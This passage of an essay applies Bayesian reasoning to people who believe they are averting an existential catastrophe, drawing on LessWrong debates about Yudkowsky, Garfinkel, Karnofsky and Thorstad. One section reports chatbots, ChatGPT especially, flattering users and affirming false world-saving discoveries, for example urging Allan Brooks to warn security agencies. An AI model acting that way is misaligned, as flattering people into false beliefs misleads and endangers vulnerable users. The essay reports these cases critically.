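| Chance that the century is decisive | One decisive person | Ten thousand decisive people |
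|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 800 million |
| 5% | 1 in 160 billion | 1 in 16 million |

Reaching even odds from these starting points takes between 24 and 43 bits of evidence. That is far fewer than 226, but looking around the room no longer provides any of them. The evidence has to be about the person's situation.

Some of the evidence needed can come simply from a person's job. Suppose that two hundred officers in the world judge whether missile warnings are genuine, and that the decisive person this century will be one of them. Each officer then has a 1 in 200 chance of being that person, compared with 1 in 8 billion for someone we know nothing about. Knowing that someone holds such a post therefore provides about 25 bits of evidence. Working in a research field of two hundred people provides as much only if the decisive act will come from that field, which is much less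 certain than that a false alarm would reach a duty officer.

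## Which evidence separates a correct claimant from a mistaken one

Most people who think they are averting an existential catastrophe can't cite a duty roster as evidence, so they offer other evidence, such as their record of predictions or the experts who agree with them. Any such evidence supports their claim only to the extent that mistaken claimants are less likely than correct ones to have it.

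Working very long hours doesn't show that someone is really saving the world, because people who are wrong about saving it work long hours too. The hours feel like support because we would expect them from someone who is right, and people often ask whether evidence fits a claim instead of whether it separates correct claimants from mistaken ones.

### Ten thousand claimants

Suppose that 10,000 people sincerely believe they are averting an existential catastrophe, and that one of them is right. There are about eight billion people in the world, so a sincere claimant is 800,000 times as likely to be the one who is right as someone picked at random. But all 10,000 are sincere, so sincerity cannot help us choose among them, and each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

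Suppose that a professor in the relevant field has endorsed one claimant's work. The correct claimant would certainly have such an endorsement, but so would 1% of the 9,999 mistaken ones, which is about 100 people. One of the roughly 101 endorsed claimants is therefore right. The endorsement raises the probability that a claimant is right a hundredfold, but only to about 1%, so an endorsed claimant is still about 99% likely to be mistaken. It is easy to confuse this probability with the share of mistaken claimants who have an endorsement, which is 1%.

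Suppose the same claimant also correctly predicted a surprising measurement. Again, the correct claimant would certainly have done this, and so would 1% of mistaken claimants. If the endorsement and the prediction are independent, about one of the 100 endorsed but mistaken claimants will also have predicted the measurement. That leaves two people, one of whom is right, so the probability that this claimant is right is about 50%.

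Even this figure holds only if one of the 10,000 is right. If the century has only a 5% chance of being decisive, as on Ord's higher prior, there may well be no correct claimant among them, and the endorsement and the prediction together give a probability of about 5% instead of 50%.

The calculation also depends heavily on the two signs being independent. If the second sign were an invitation to speak at a conference that the same professor organises, instead of the prediction, perhaps half of the people the professor endorses would have it. About 50 mistaken claimants would then have both signs, and the probability that a claimant with both is right would rise only from 1% to 2%.

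| Share of endorsed but mistaken claimants who also have the other sign | Mistaken claimants with both signs | Chance that a claimant with both is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% |
| 50% | 50 | 2% |
| 100% | 100 | 1% |

A claimant with an endorsement, an invitation, a newspaper profile and a prize may have passed only one test, rather than four, if the endorsement led to the other three.

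### People whom chatbots convinced

Since 2025, some people have mistakenly come to believe, during long conversations with AI chatbots, that they had made world-changing discoveries. These cases are useful here because the chat logs preserve the evidence these people had.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, came close to believing that he was averting a catastrophe. According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi on 6 May 2025 and suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT praised the idea and named it "chronoarithmics". Within days its messages claimed that the two of them had cracked modern cryptography, on which banks and governments depend. At its urging, Brooks sent warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and other bodies. He later wrote to the chatbot that he had felt "the weight of HUMANITY"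 on his shoulders.

Brooks was sincere, and he was soon spending more than ten hours a day on the work. Four old friends were enthusiastic when he sent them screenshots. He also doubted himself and repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy, which it always denied. In *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, multifoliaterose had argued that people fit new facts into flattering stories about themselves, and that the only potential protection was learning to take pride in self-doubt. Brooks had self-doubt, but he mostly took it to ChatGPT, the source of his flattering story. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's own safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages. ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks unwaveringly in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. It would probably have agreed just as readily with a different false theory.

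Brooks twice asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for a second opinion. The first time his prompts were leading, and Gemini answered that he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable. The same could be said of almost any grand theory, even a worthless one. On 24 May he described the discovery neutrally, as a hypothetical, and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance of such a discovery at "approaching 0%". He spent half an hour relaying each chatbot's arguments to the other, and by the end he no longer believed any of it.

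He was rather lucky that this worked. In a test described in an article on McGill University's website, researchers fed Gemini a made-up delusion. When they told it they were going to a tall building to share their message with the world, it wished them luck. 404 Media reported that researchers in New York and London tested five chatbots with an invented vulnerable user and found some much riskier than others. Stanford University researchers found that larger and newer models were not consistently better. A second chatbot may therefore share the first one's tendency to agree, in which case its approval is not independent evidence that the claim is correct.

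A week earlier, a cryptography expert had offered Brooks a better check by sending him puzzles to crack with his new method. The result would have depended on whether the method really broke modern codes, not on how much anybody admired Brooks.

Milton also describes Joe Alary, who thought that he and a chatbot were close to a unified theory of physics. He went on believing this even after his therapist called the police and he spent time in a psychiatric ward. He stopped after programmers he had hired looked at his work and found only meaningless pseudo-code, because he had been saving over the same file day after day. Their inspection of his work convinced him when other people's opinions of his state of mind had not. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer whom ChatGPT had praised as a visionary physicist, had no such check, and realised that his ideas were nonsense only after his wife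 had left him.

No available study shows how many people hold beliefs like these. Researchers who examined a large set of real conversations found a severe potential for "reality distortion" in fewer than one in a thousand, according to the technology site Futurism. They also found that moderate or severe "disempowerment", their broader category, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. These rates are per conversation and cover far more than beliefs about saving the world.

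Another team's more detailed study of chat logs from people who had been harmed found flattery or excessive agreement in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and delusional ideas in nearly half of all messages, Futurism reported. OpenAI objected to a study of this kind in March 2026, saying that the researchers had picked users who reported harm and that the results did not reflect typical use (Business Standard, 2026). That is a fair objection to using such studies to estimate how common these cases are. A support group that Brooks helps to run had more than 200 members by January 2026, but some are relatives of the people affected.

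Chatbots probably make some signs that a claimant is right less informative. A fluent technical paper used to take years of training to write. If the share of mistaken claimants who can produce one rises from 1% to 20%, the chance that a claimant with such a paper is right falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000.

### How the usual signs fare

Conviction is little better than sincerity for telling correct claimants from mistaken ones, and it may even count against a claimant. Someone who has looked hard for mistakes in their own reasoning usually knows of a few they cannot rule out, so complete certainty may be more common among people who have not looked.

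Intelligence does little to separate correct claimants from mistaken ones, because most claimants who get a serious hearing are already intelligent, and intelligent people are also good at defending their mistakes. It does exclude some people. For example, an engineer who cannot do the mathematics for a deflection mission will not save the mission by correcting an error in the calculations.

Admirers usually hear of a claimant from other admirers and start out sympathetic, so a thousand followers may represent only a few people's judgements, copied by the rest. Their support would be strong evidence if each of them had examined the claim and might have rejected it.

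How much a persuasive argument counts as evidence depends on whom it persuades. If one wrong argument in ten on some subject would convince a particular reader, then that reader's being convinced has a likelihood ratio of at most ten. The ratio is close to one when a reader with no training in cryptography assesses a claim to have broken a code. An argument that a danger is real also doesn't show that a particular person is averting it. A flawless argument that asteroids threaten civilisation equally supports the claims of everyone who works on asteroids.

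Expert agreement is better, provided that the experts judged independently and agreed with the claim itself. In the 2010 dispute, one commenter cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's good opinion of Yudkowsky. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had invited Yudkowsky to write two chapters of a volume on global catastrophic risks. The invitation is evidence that Yudkowsky was not a crank, which was the commenter's point, but it is hardly evidence that averting a catastrophe depended on him, because an editor would invite a knowledgeable author either way.

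The most useful sign before the event is an intermediate result that other people have checked. The asteroid engineer can give her raw data to a team that has not seen her answer and ask it to calculate where the uncorrected mission would go. If she is wrong, the team will probably find out. Another commenter asked SIAI for something like this in 2010, saying that scientists had not tested its ideas in the usual way and that it needed more to show than speculative essays. Others replied that the institute had published academic papers, and that past data could not give straightforward evidence about a future AI. The point about data has some force, since nobody can test an existential catastrophe by causing one. But a theory about a future danger usually depends on smaller claims that someone can test now. If a claimant cannot name any, outsiders have little to judge by except the claimant's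 reputation.

### Assessing a track record

A successful prediction is impressive when other people thought it unlikely and we know how many other predictions the person made. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) illustrates how hard such predictions are to assess. Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI with the wrong goals was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than the estimate of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time.

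He gave six examples of what he regarded as overconfidence by Yudkowsky, two of which he considered fairly clear-cut. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team would build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

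Garfinkel's three further examples were more open to dispute. First, in a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, after which the AI would improve itself extremely fast. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which Garfinkel thought fitted the following decade better, though he noted that Hanson had also praised an AI project that came to look like a dead end. Second, Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had important gaps, and had relied too much on arguments from the mathematics of rational choice. Third, Yudkowsky did not seem to have acknowledged these mistakes or taken them into account.

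Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller review would surely give a better impression. The selection matters because someone who makes 60 predictions and gets 90% right has six failures, and so does someone who makes ten and gets 40% right. A reader who sees only the six failures can't tell these people apart without knowing how many predictions the reviewer looked through to find them.

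One commenter objected strongly to the choice of examples. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the clear-cut mistakes, and he tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. He had described the forecast about his own AI as "only a guess" that depended on funding. He still held the views behind the disputed examples, so it made no sense to fault him for not admitting they were wrong. The commenter was confident they could write an even more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism, the movement many of the readers belonged to.

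If that is true, the list has a likelihood ratio near one, because reliable and unreliable thinkers would both have such a list. Garfinkel's best answer concerned Yudkowsky's early view of nanotechnology. He replied that Yudkowsky had adopted this view after much thought and had helped to found an organisation to act on it, so it was more than a teenager's passing opinion. It also closely resembled the claim people now wanted to evaluate, since in both cases Yudkowsky gave a very high probability to near-term extinction from an emerging technology. That likeness makes the case informative even without the other five examples. Still, one early failure is a small sample, and people do learn from their mistakes.

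Another commenter thought the whole approach was mistaken, arguing that people with spotless records have mostly made no big claims and that a mixed record is unavoidable for anyone who breaks new ground. The commenter considered the effective altruism community's strong move toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade much better evidence than anything in the post. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually innovative thinker is different from giving probabilities that deserve unusual weight.

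Originality makes it more likely that a person is contributing something, but a claim to be decisive in saving the world also needs a good estimate of how likely the disaster is and how much the contribution changes that likelihood. Garfinkel distinguished Yudkowsky's role in changing the community's mind from the accuracy of his beliefs by imagining that Yudkowsky had written everything and published none of it. His beliefs would have been just as accurate, even though he would have had no influence.

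In those later reflections, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his main conclusion about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He said he should have explained how he chose his examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed an impression, and picked the first cases that came to mind, which he thought was very plausibly a biased sample. He considered dropping the rational choice example. But he still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

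A fairer review would set the rule for choosing predictions before looking at how they turned out. It would include every dated prediction that can now be checked, and compare each with what informed people expected at the time. This takes a lot of work, and both critics and admirers of a famous person have reasons to stop early.

### The class of people who think they are world-historic

A critic can ignore all these signs and argue from the failure rate alone. Many people have believed that the fate of the world depended on them, and nearly all were wrong, so this claimant is almost certainly wrong too. Khafra read multifoliaterose's rule this way in 2010 and thought that belonging to this group was strong evidence against Yudkowsky, but left open whether it outweighed the evidence about AI and the shortage of people working on it.

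Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that nobody could ever escape such a class, because someone who really was saving the world would match the pattern as well as any crank. He suggested that if his beliefs about Friendly AI were sane, his conclusions might be sane too, "no matter what patterns they match in your craziness recognition systems". Elsewhere he wrote that he knew of no even-handed rule for dismissing such ambitions that would not also have ruled out Google or Apple, along with several lesser "impossibilities" he had already achieved.

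A reference class gives a reasonable starting probability, which for each of the 10,000 claimants is 1 in 10,000. The critic's only mistake is refusing to change that figure whatever the evidence, and Yudkowsky was right to object to that refusal.

Apple is a weaker example than he supposed. Someone who in 1976 gave every hopeful founder of a computer company a 1 in 10,000 chance of building a giant would have been badly surprised by Steve Wozniak's success but right about nearly everyone else. That forecast was sensible at the time, and Apple's later sales gave everyone good reason to abandon it. Google and Apple are also selected successes, just as Garfinkel's six examples were selected failures. A commenter pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky that overconfidence is pervasive among entrepreneurs.

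A harder problem is that everyone belongs to many classes. Yudkowsky belonged to the class of people who thought their work was vital to the world, but also to the class of people who were among the first to work on a neglected danger, and the second class has a better record. Each side can keep proposing whichever class suits it, which some LessWrong users call reference class tennis. A narrower class helps only if somebody knows how its members fared and both sides would have accepted it before they saw whom it favoured.

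Another forum user agreed that many people had wrongly thought they stood at history's turning point, but argued that his case was different because of what his belief implied he should do. It implied that he should read textbooks and think about hard problems in computer science, and he said he would be far more careful if it had implied that he should seize power. This is a fair reason to suspect him of self-interest less than we would suspect a conqueror, but it doesn't distinguish him from Brooks, who also spent his days on what he took to be mathematics.

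Under Multifoliaterose's visible-deed rule, a claimant can leave the class of mistaken claimants only after performing a visible deed. The commenter who had broken the claim into steps under *The Importance of Self-Doubt* accepted that such a deed would be good evidence, but denied that we can demand it in every case. Other observations can separate a claimant from that class earlier. Brooks could have left the class of mistaken codebreakers by solving the cryptographer's puzzles while somebody watched. The asteroid engineer can leave a similar class if the team that has not seen her answer finds the same error. A theorist can do so by publishing several predictions that rivals reject and that turn out to be true. An officer on the duty roster was never in such a class, because his claim to be in a position to matter does not rest on his opinion of himself.

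Most people who turn out not to be cranks belong to the much larger group of competent people working on real dangers, and hardly any of them will ever perform a pivotal act. Solving the puzzles would have shown that Brooks could break codes, but he would still have needed to show that a catastrophe was coming and how much his warnings reduced the risk.

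## How to estimate one person's effect in numbers

People usually estimate one person's effect on an existential risk by breaking the path from the danger to the person into steps, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. The asteroid engineer's path has four steps, and the figures are invented.

| What has to be true | What the figure takes for granted | Probability |
|---|---|---|
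| A civilisation-ending asteroid will hit this century unless somebody deflects it | Nothing | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deflection can work | The asteroid is coming | 1 in 2 |
| Her project deflects it | The asteroid is coming and deflection can work | 1 in 5 |
| Without her, it would have hit | All of the above | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying these gives *S*, the probability that her act saves humanity: 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

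An estimator who neglects the middle column and takes every figure from the world as it is today will get the wrong answer. If astronomers found such an asteroid, governments would spend enormous sums on deflecting it, so the chance of success should be higher than present budgets suggest. Thousands of other engineers would also join the effort, so the chance that success depended on her should be lower.

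The last link is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on whether somebody else would have done her part. It can help to compare the project's chance of success with and without her. If it is 20% with her and 19.8% without her, she adds 0.2 percentage points, a hundredth of the project's total chance. The difference can also be negative, since some people make their projects worse.

### One in a billion or one in ten thousand

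The 2010 dispute on LessWrong contains a real attempt at such an estimate. In reply to multifoliaterose's figure of less than one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for Yudkowsky's chance of playing a critical role in his Friendly AI project, a commenter offered three figures:

- a 10% chance that general AI is easy enough for the world to build in the next few decades
- a 1% chance that, if so, a team of "supergeniuses" can build the Friendly kind first
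- an independent 10% chance that Yudkowsky succeeds in putting together such a team

The product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, as the commenter said. The commenter then argued that even a sceptic should end up well above 10⁻⁹. Suppose the sceptic is 90% confident in a model that gives 10⁻⁹ and gives this one only a 10% chance of being right:

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is also correct. The pessimistic model contributes almost nothing to the total. To keep the estimate at 10⁻⁹, multifoliaterose would have had to be more than 99.999% sure that the optimistic model was wrong.

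Another commenter worked backwards from the 10⁻⁹, assuming that there is only a 1% chance that anyone builds general AI reasonably soon, and that ten critical roles then go at random to qualified people. If *N* people are qualified, Yudkowsky's chance of filling one of the roles is 0.01 × 10 ÷ *N*, which equals 10⁻⁹ only if *N* is a hundred million. The commenter counted 3.3 million people in all computing and mathematical occupations, perhaps one in a hundred of whom had heard of Friendly AI.

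Multifoliaterose answered that productivity in pure mathematics varies by many orders of magnitude and that Friendly AI research is probably similar. He argued that the most talented people had probably not started on the problem, so the roles would not go to people at random. He also objected that the calculation assumed Friendly AI would arrive before unfriendly AI. These are good objections to the simple model, but they would have to lower the estimate a lot to support his figure. Even if all 3.3 million people were candidates, an equal share would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times his figure, and Yudkowsky was one of the few already working on the problem.

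The estimate of 10⁻⁴ covers only whether Yudkowsky would play a critical role, which is not the same as averting a catastrophe. He would avert one only if the AI that somebody else would have built was also catastrophic and no other team was ready to build a Friendly one. If each of these conditions has a probability of one half, the estimate falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

All three inputs are now out of date. The 10% for general AI looks too low, since several large companies are openly trying to build it and have made rapid progress. But their progress has required thousands of staff and billions of dollars' worth of computing, so a small, hand-picked team is much less likely to build it first. Raising the first input to 50% and cutting the second to one in 100,000 would lower the product to 5 × 10⁻⁷, even though the danger had become more likely. The third input, Yudkowsky's chance of assembling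 such a team, now matters less because the team would probably lose anyway. The estimate also leaves out other routes to the outcome, such as persuasion, which multifoliaterose thought Yudkowsky was better at.

Multifoliaterose was not convinced by the mixture of models and felt that similar remarks could justify nearly anything. Allan Brooks, who thought he had broken modern cryptography, is a test case. He could have said that his theory had a 10% chance of being sound and that, if it was, his warnings had a one in a thousand chance of saving civilisation, which gives a one in 10,000 chance overall. The arithmetic is correct, but Brooks had no grounds for the 10%.

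One way to check such reasoning is to count the people who could make the same argument with equally good support. If there are ten critical roles, at most a million people can each have a 10⁻⁵ chance of filling one. Giving that chance to all eight billion people would imply 80,000 critical roles. In 2010 far fewer than a million people had as good a claim to be working on Friendly AI as Yudkowsky did, so 10⁻⁵ passes this test. Multifoliaterose was right that the method can be abused, but that does not justify his own figure. Even at 10⁻⁵, there is a 99.999% chance that Yudkowsky plays no critical role.

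### When the argument itself is wrong

The sceptic's 10% allowance is a rough application of a general rule. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out, an expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability if the expert's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the proposition that the argument is sound. Then:

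P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

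The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cited a statistical model which estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted.

To estimate P(*A*), they separated an argument's theory, its model and its calculations:

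P(*A*) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

For the engineer, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity, which is about as reliable as a theory can be. The model might leave out a planet whose pull matters. The calculations might contain a slip, like the mix-up between metric and imperial units that led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though mistakes can kill. Ord and colleagues thought a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation was not unreasonable for risk assessors, and a long calculation has many such steps. For someone working on a danger that has never occurred, the theory is probably weaker than the model or the calculations.

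Accounting for the chance that an argument is flawed lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones. Suppose a claimant calculates a 90% chance that their work will avert a catastrophe, but arguments of this kind are sound only one time in ten. If the argument fails, their chance is the same as that of anyone in a similar position, say one in a million. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1 plus a negligible amount, or about 9%. Checking the argument by an independent method helps, because a result that both methods support is unsound only if both are flawed. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

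### Shrinking a rough estimate

An estimate can also be unreliable just because its inputs are guesses, even if it contains no particular mistake. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed this problem in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples is a beer-rating website that treats every beer as if it already had ten average reviews, of 3.66 stars each. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars therefore scores 4.70, higher than a beer with only three reviews, all five-star, which scores 3.97.

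Karnofsky argued that donors should treat estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. Suppose that comparable actions have an average effect *m*, with variance *σ*², and that an estimate *e* of one action's effect has an error with variance *τ*². If both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the best adjusted estimate is:

(*m*/*σ*² + *e*/*τ*²) ÷ (1/*σ*² + 1/*τ*²)

If the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 1 shrinks to 5. With a standard error of 10, it shrinks to about 0.1.

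Karnofsky was particularly interested in wild claims, for which the error is about as large as the estimate. The adjusted value of an estimate *X* is then *X*/(*X*² + 1). This is 0.5 when *X* is 1, about 0.1 when it is 10 and about 0.001 when it is 1,000, so the adjusted value falls towards zero as the claim becomes more extravagant. Karnofsky used this to answer people who say an action is still worthwhile even if the analysis behind it is 99.99% likely to be wrong. They value the action at 0.01% of *X*, which grows without limit as *X* does.

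*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that shrinkage is real but argues that it is usually less severe than this. The extreme result depends on using a bell curve as the prior, which makes very large effects practically impossible. Before any evidence, an effect ten standard deviations above the average is about 10²² times less probable than an average one. Carl Shulman had observed that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charity in rich ones. On a bell curve, a charity more than seven standard deviations above the average should turn up less than once in hundreds of billions, so such a prior can rule out things that have already happened.

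The reply offered an alternative distribution with a thicker tail, in which one charity in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Finding that one in a million is not hopeless, because a donor can rule out most of the others by learning what kind of work they do. According to the reply, there is also a risk of counting the prior twice. If the engineer was already sceptical when she made her estimate, shrinking it again for the same reasons will make it too low.

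Karnofsky responded that he had only ever thought the adjustment defeated the case for charities that rely on the size of the stakes and give no strong argument for their impact, not the case for existential-risk charity in general. The two sides therefore disagreed less than their titles suggest, though they still disagreed about how fast the probability of an effect falls as its size grows.

An all-or-nothing model, which the reply also used, suits a pivotal act better than a bell curve does. In that model, the adjusted effect is the full effect multiplied by the probability that the claim is right. That probability depends on the prior and the likelihood ratio, as it did for the 10,000 claimants.

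### The best-looking of many options

Both corrections matter more when someone has selected an estimate because it was high. Suppose the engineer compares ten projects that would all reduce the risk equally, and her estimates of them contain random errors with a standard deviation of *s*. The highest of ten such errors is on average about 1.5*s* above zero, and the highest of a hundred about 2.5*s*. She will choose the project with the highest estimate and will probably be disappointed, although no single estimate was biased. This is the optimizer's curse. If *k* is the option with the highest estimate *e*ₖ, and *v*ₖ is its true value, then on average:

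*e*ₖ − *v*ₖ > 0

Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) applied the optimizer's curse to choosing charities. People who choose by intuition are also subject to it, because they still compare uncertain options and pick the one that looks best.

A LessWrong commenter objected that a donor needs only the right ranking, so it doesn't matter if every estimate is too high. This is fair when all the estimates are equally noisy. Otherwise, the noisiest tend to rank highest, and estimates of existential-risk work are much noisier than estimates of mosquito nets' effects. Estimating the size of one person's effect also takes more than a ranking. Shrinking every estimate toward a prior before choosing removes the optimizer's curse, provided that the prior is right.

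The same thing happens when the public chooses among claimants. If 10,000 people estimate their own importance and newspapers write about the one with the highest estimate, the estimate that readers see will mostly reflect a large error.

### What published estimates imply for one career

Few published estimates give the risk reduced per person, but some give it per dollar, which we can convert. The most-cited work on biological risks is by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017). According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), they assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its original level, and they estimated that level by three methods, with very different results. For asteroids, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* made a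 rough calculation that assumed a one in a million chance of an extinction-level impact per century and a cost of about $100 million for the surveys that ruled out an imminent one.

Suppose a career costs $200,000 a year for forty years, or $8 million, and that this money does as much good as the average dollar in each programme. Counting only the risk in this century, the estimates imply:

| Work | Risk per century without it | Reduction per dollar | Reduction per career |
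|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid surveys | 0.0001% | 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 in 12.5 million |
| Biosecurity, highest risk estimate | 0.5% to 2% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 625 million to 1 in 156 million |
| Biosecurity, middle estimate | 0.005% to 0.014% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 63 billion to 1 in 22 billion |
| Biosecurity, lowest estimate | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 2 trillion to 1 in 39 billion |

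If the work creates no new danger, a career that reduces the risk by one in 156 million has a one in 156 million chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe. Someone a hundred times as effective as the average dollar would have a chance of about one in 1.6 million.

The asteroid figure is probably too high. The surveys can only find an asteroid, but the calculation also credits them with its deflection, which somebody else would have had to carry out and pay for. Ord and colleagues also cite a rate for large impacts of about one in a billion per year, a tenth of the rate assumed here. The biosecurity figures depend just as heavily on the assumption that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%. If it cut the risk by 10%, every career figure would be ten times higher.

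### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad argued that calculations like these exaggerate the case for reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. Some of his criticisms affect how much risk a person can claim to have removed, and others affect only the estimated value of removing it.

One criticism is that people overestimate their effect by ignoring background risk, meaning all the dangers their work does not touch. Suppose the total risk this century is 20%, of which biological risk makes up 2 percentage points. Cutting biological risk by 1%, from 2 to 1.98 percentage points, lowers the total from 20% to 19.98%, a relative reduction of 0.1%. Someone who claims a 1% reduction in existential risk has overstated the relative reduction tenfold.

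Another is that people confuse the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over all of them. If the risk per century is *r*, the risk over *N* centuries is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

Bostrom calculated the value of cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, in a future that might last a billion years. Thorstad replied that for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long, the risk in every century must be less than two in a million, about 100,000 times lower than many estimates of the risk this century. So a reduction that sounds tiny may be more than people alive today could achieve.

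His point depends on later risks staying high, but a claimant should still say which period they mean. Suppose the engineer cuts this century's risk by a full percentage point, and every later century has a 1% risk. She may well have averted a catastrophe this century, but she has raised humanity's chance of surviving a thousand centuries by less than one in two million.

Background risk also affects the value of what she saves, since a world that escapes one danger may soon fall to another. With ten billion people alive in every century, Thorstad calculated that cutting this century's biological risk *b* by 1% adds about

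10¹² × 0.01*b* ÷ *r*

expected years of life, where *r* is now the total risk per century. If *b* is 0.5%, the $250 billion programme costs about $1,000 per year of life when the total risk is 20%, and about $50 when it is 1%. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. The programme removes exactly the same amount of risk this century in both cases.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad used the same reasoning to argue that a higher present risk does not generally make reducing it more valuable. In a simple model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*, however high the risk is. Removing a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. The main way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that the risk will soon fall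 to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad doubted. A higher present risk does, however, make it more probable that somebody performs a pivotal act, because it raises the first probability in the chain.

Thorstad's criticism of population forecasts is only about value. Estimates of 10¹⁶ future lives assume that the population will stay near the most the Earth can support. If birth rates settle at the low levels that many demographers expect, perhaps only twenty or thirty billion more people will be born.

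The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replied that these corrections reduce the estimated value too little to matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever become almost completely safe, and a 10% chance that it would survive long enough to do so after escaping one catastrophe. The value of preventing that catastrophe falls by a factor of 100, which is little compared with a possible future of 10⁵² people. A commenter answered that the argument then relies on further assumptions, such as advanced AI that removes nearly all other risks, and that many funders would find these much less attractive. If Bentham's Bulldog is right, the engineer's one in a billion chance of averting a catastrophe may be extremely valuable, but the argument doesn't make the engineer any more likely to avert one.

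## How to show that nobody else would have done it

The engineer's estimate of one in a billion included a 1 in 100 chance that the asteroid would have hit without her. She can defend the 1 in 100 figure only if she knows what other people would have done.

*'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) uses the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations to show why this matters. If she had turned the job down, somebody else would probably have taken it, so her real effect is smaller than a hundred lives. But 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, warns that many people had carried this argument too far, since it doesn't show how much smaller her effect is. Perhaps the employer would have found nobody else at that salary, or the next-best candidate would have been much worse. The charity apologised for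 having presented the argument too simply, which may have put some people off useful jobs.

The engineer can estimate her own replaceability from the same two considerations. Suppose there was an 80% chance that her agency would have filled her post with someone else, and a 75% chance that this person would have caught the error. If nobody outside that post would have caught it, her replaceability is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The candidate she beat to the job may do good in their current one, but that doesn't affect whether the asteroid mission depended on her.

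### The same time, later or never

If a person had not acted, someone else might have done the same thing at the same time, someone else might have done it later, or nobody might have done it. The second case is probably the most common in research, though people who argue about whether a claimant is replaceable often consider only the other two. In the second case, the value of the person's work depends on how much danger falls within the delay it prevented.

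Let *h* be the yearly risk of catastrophe before some piece of work is finished, and *h*′ the yearly risk afterwards. If the work arrives *d* years earlier because of one person, and the risks are small, that person has removed a risk of about:

*d* × (*h* − *h*′)

In the engineer's calculation, a civilisation-ending asteroid had a one in a million chance of arriving this century, or 10⁻⁸ a year. If she builds a deflection system that halves this risk, and somebody else would have built one two years later, she has reduced the probability of catastrophe by 2 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. If nobody else would have built one this century, she has reduced it by 100 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times as much.

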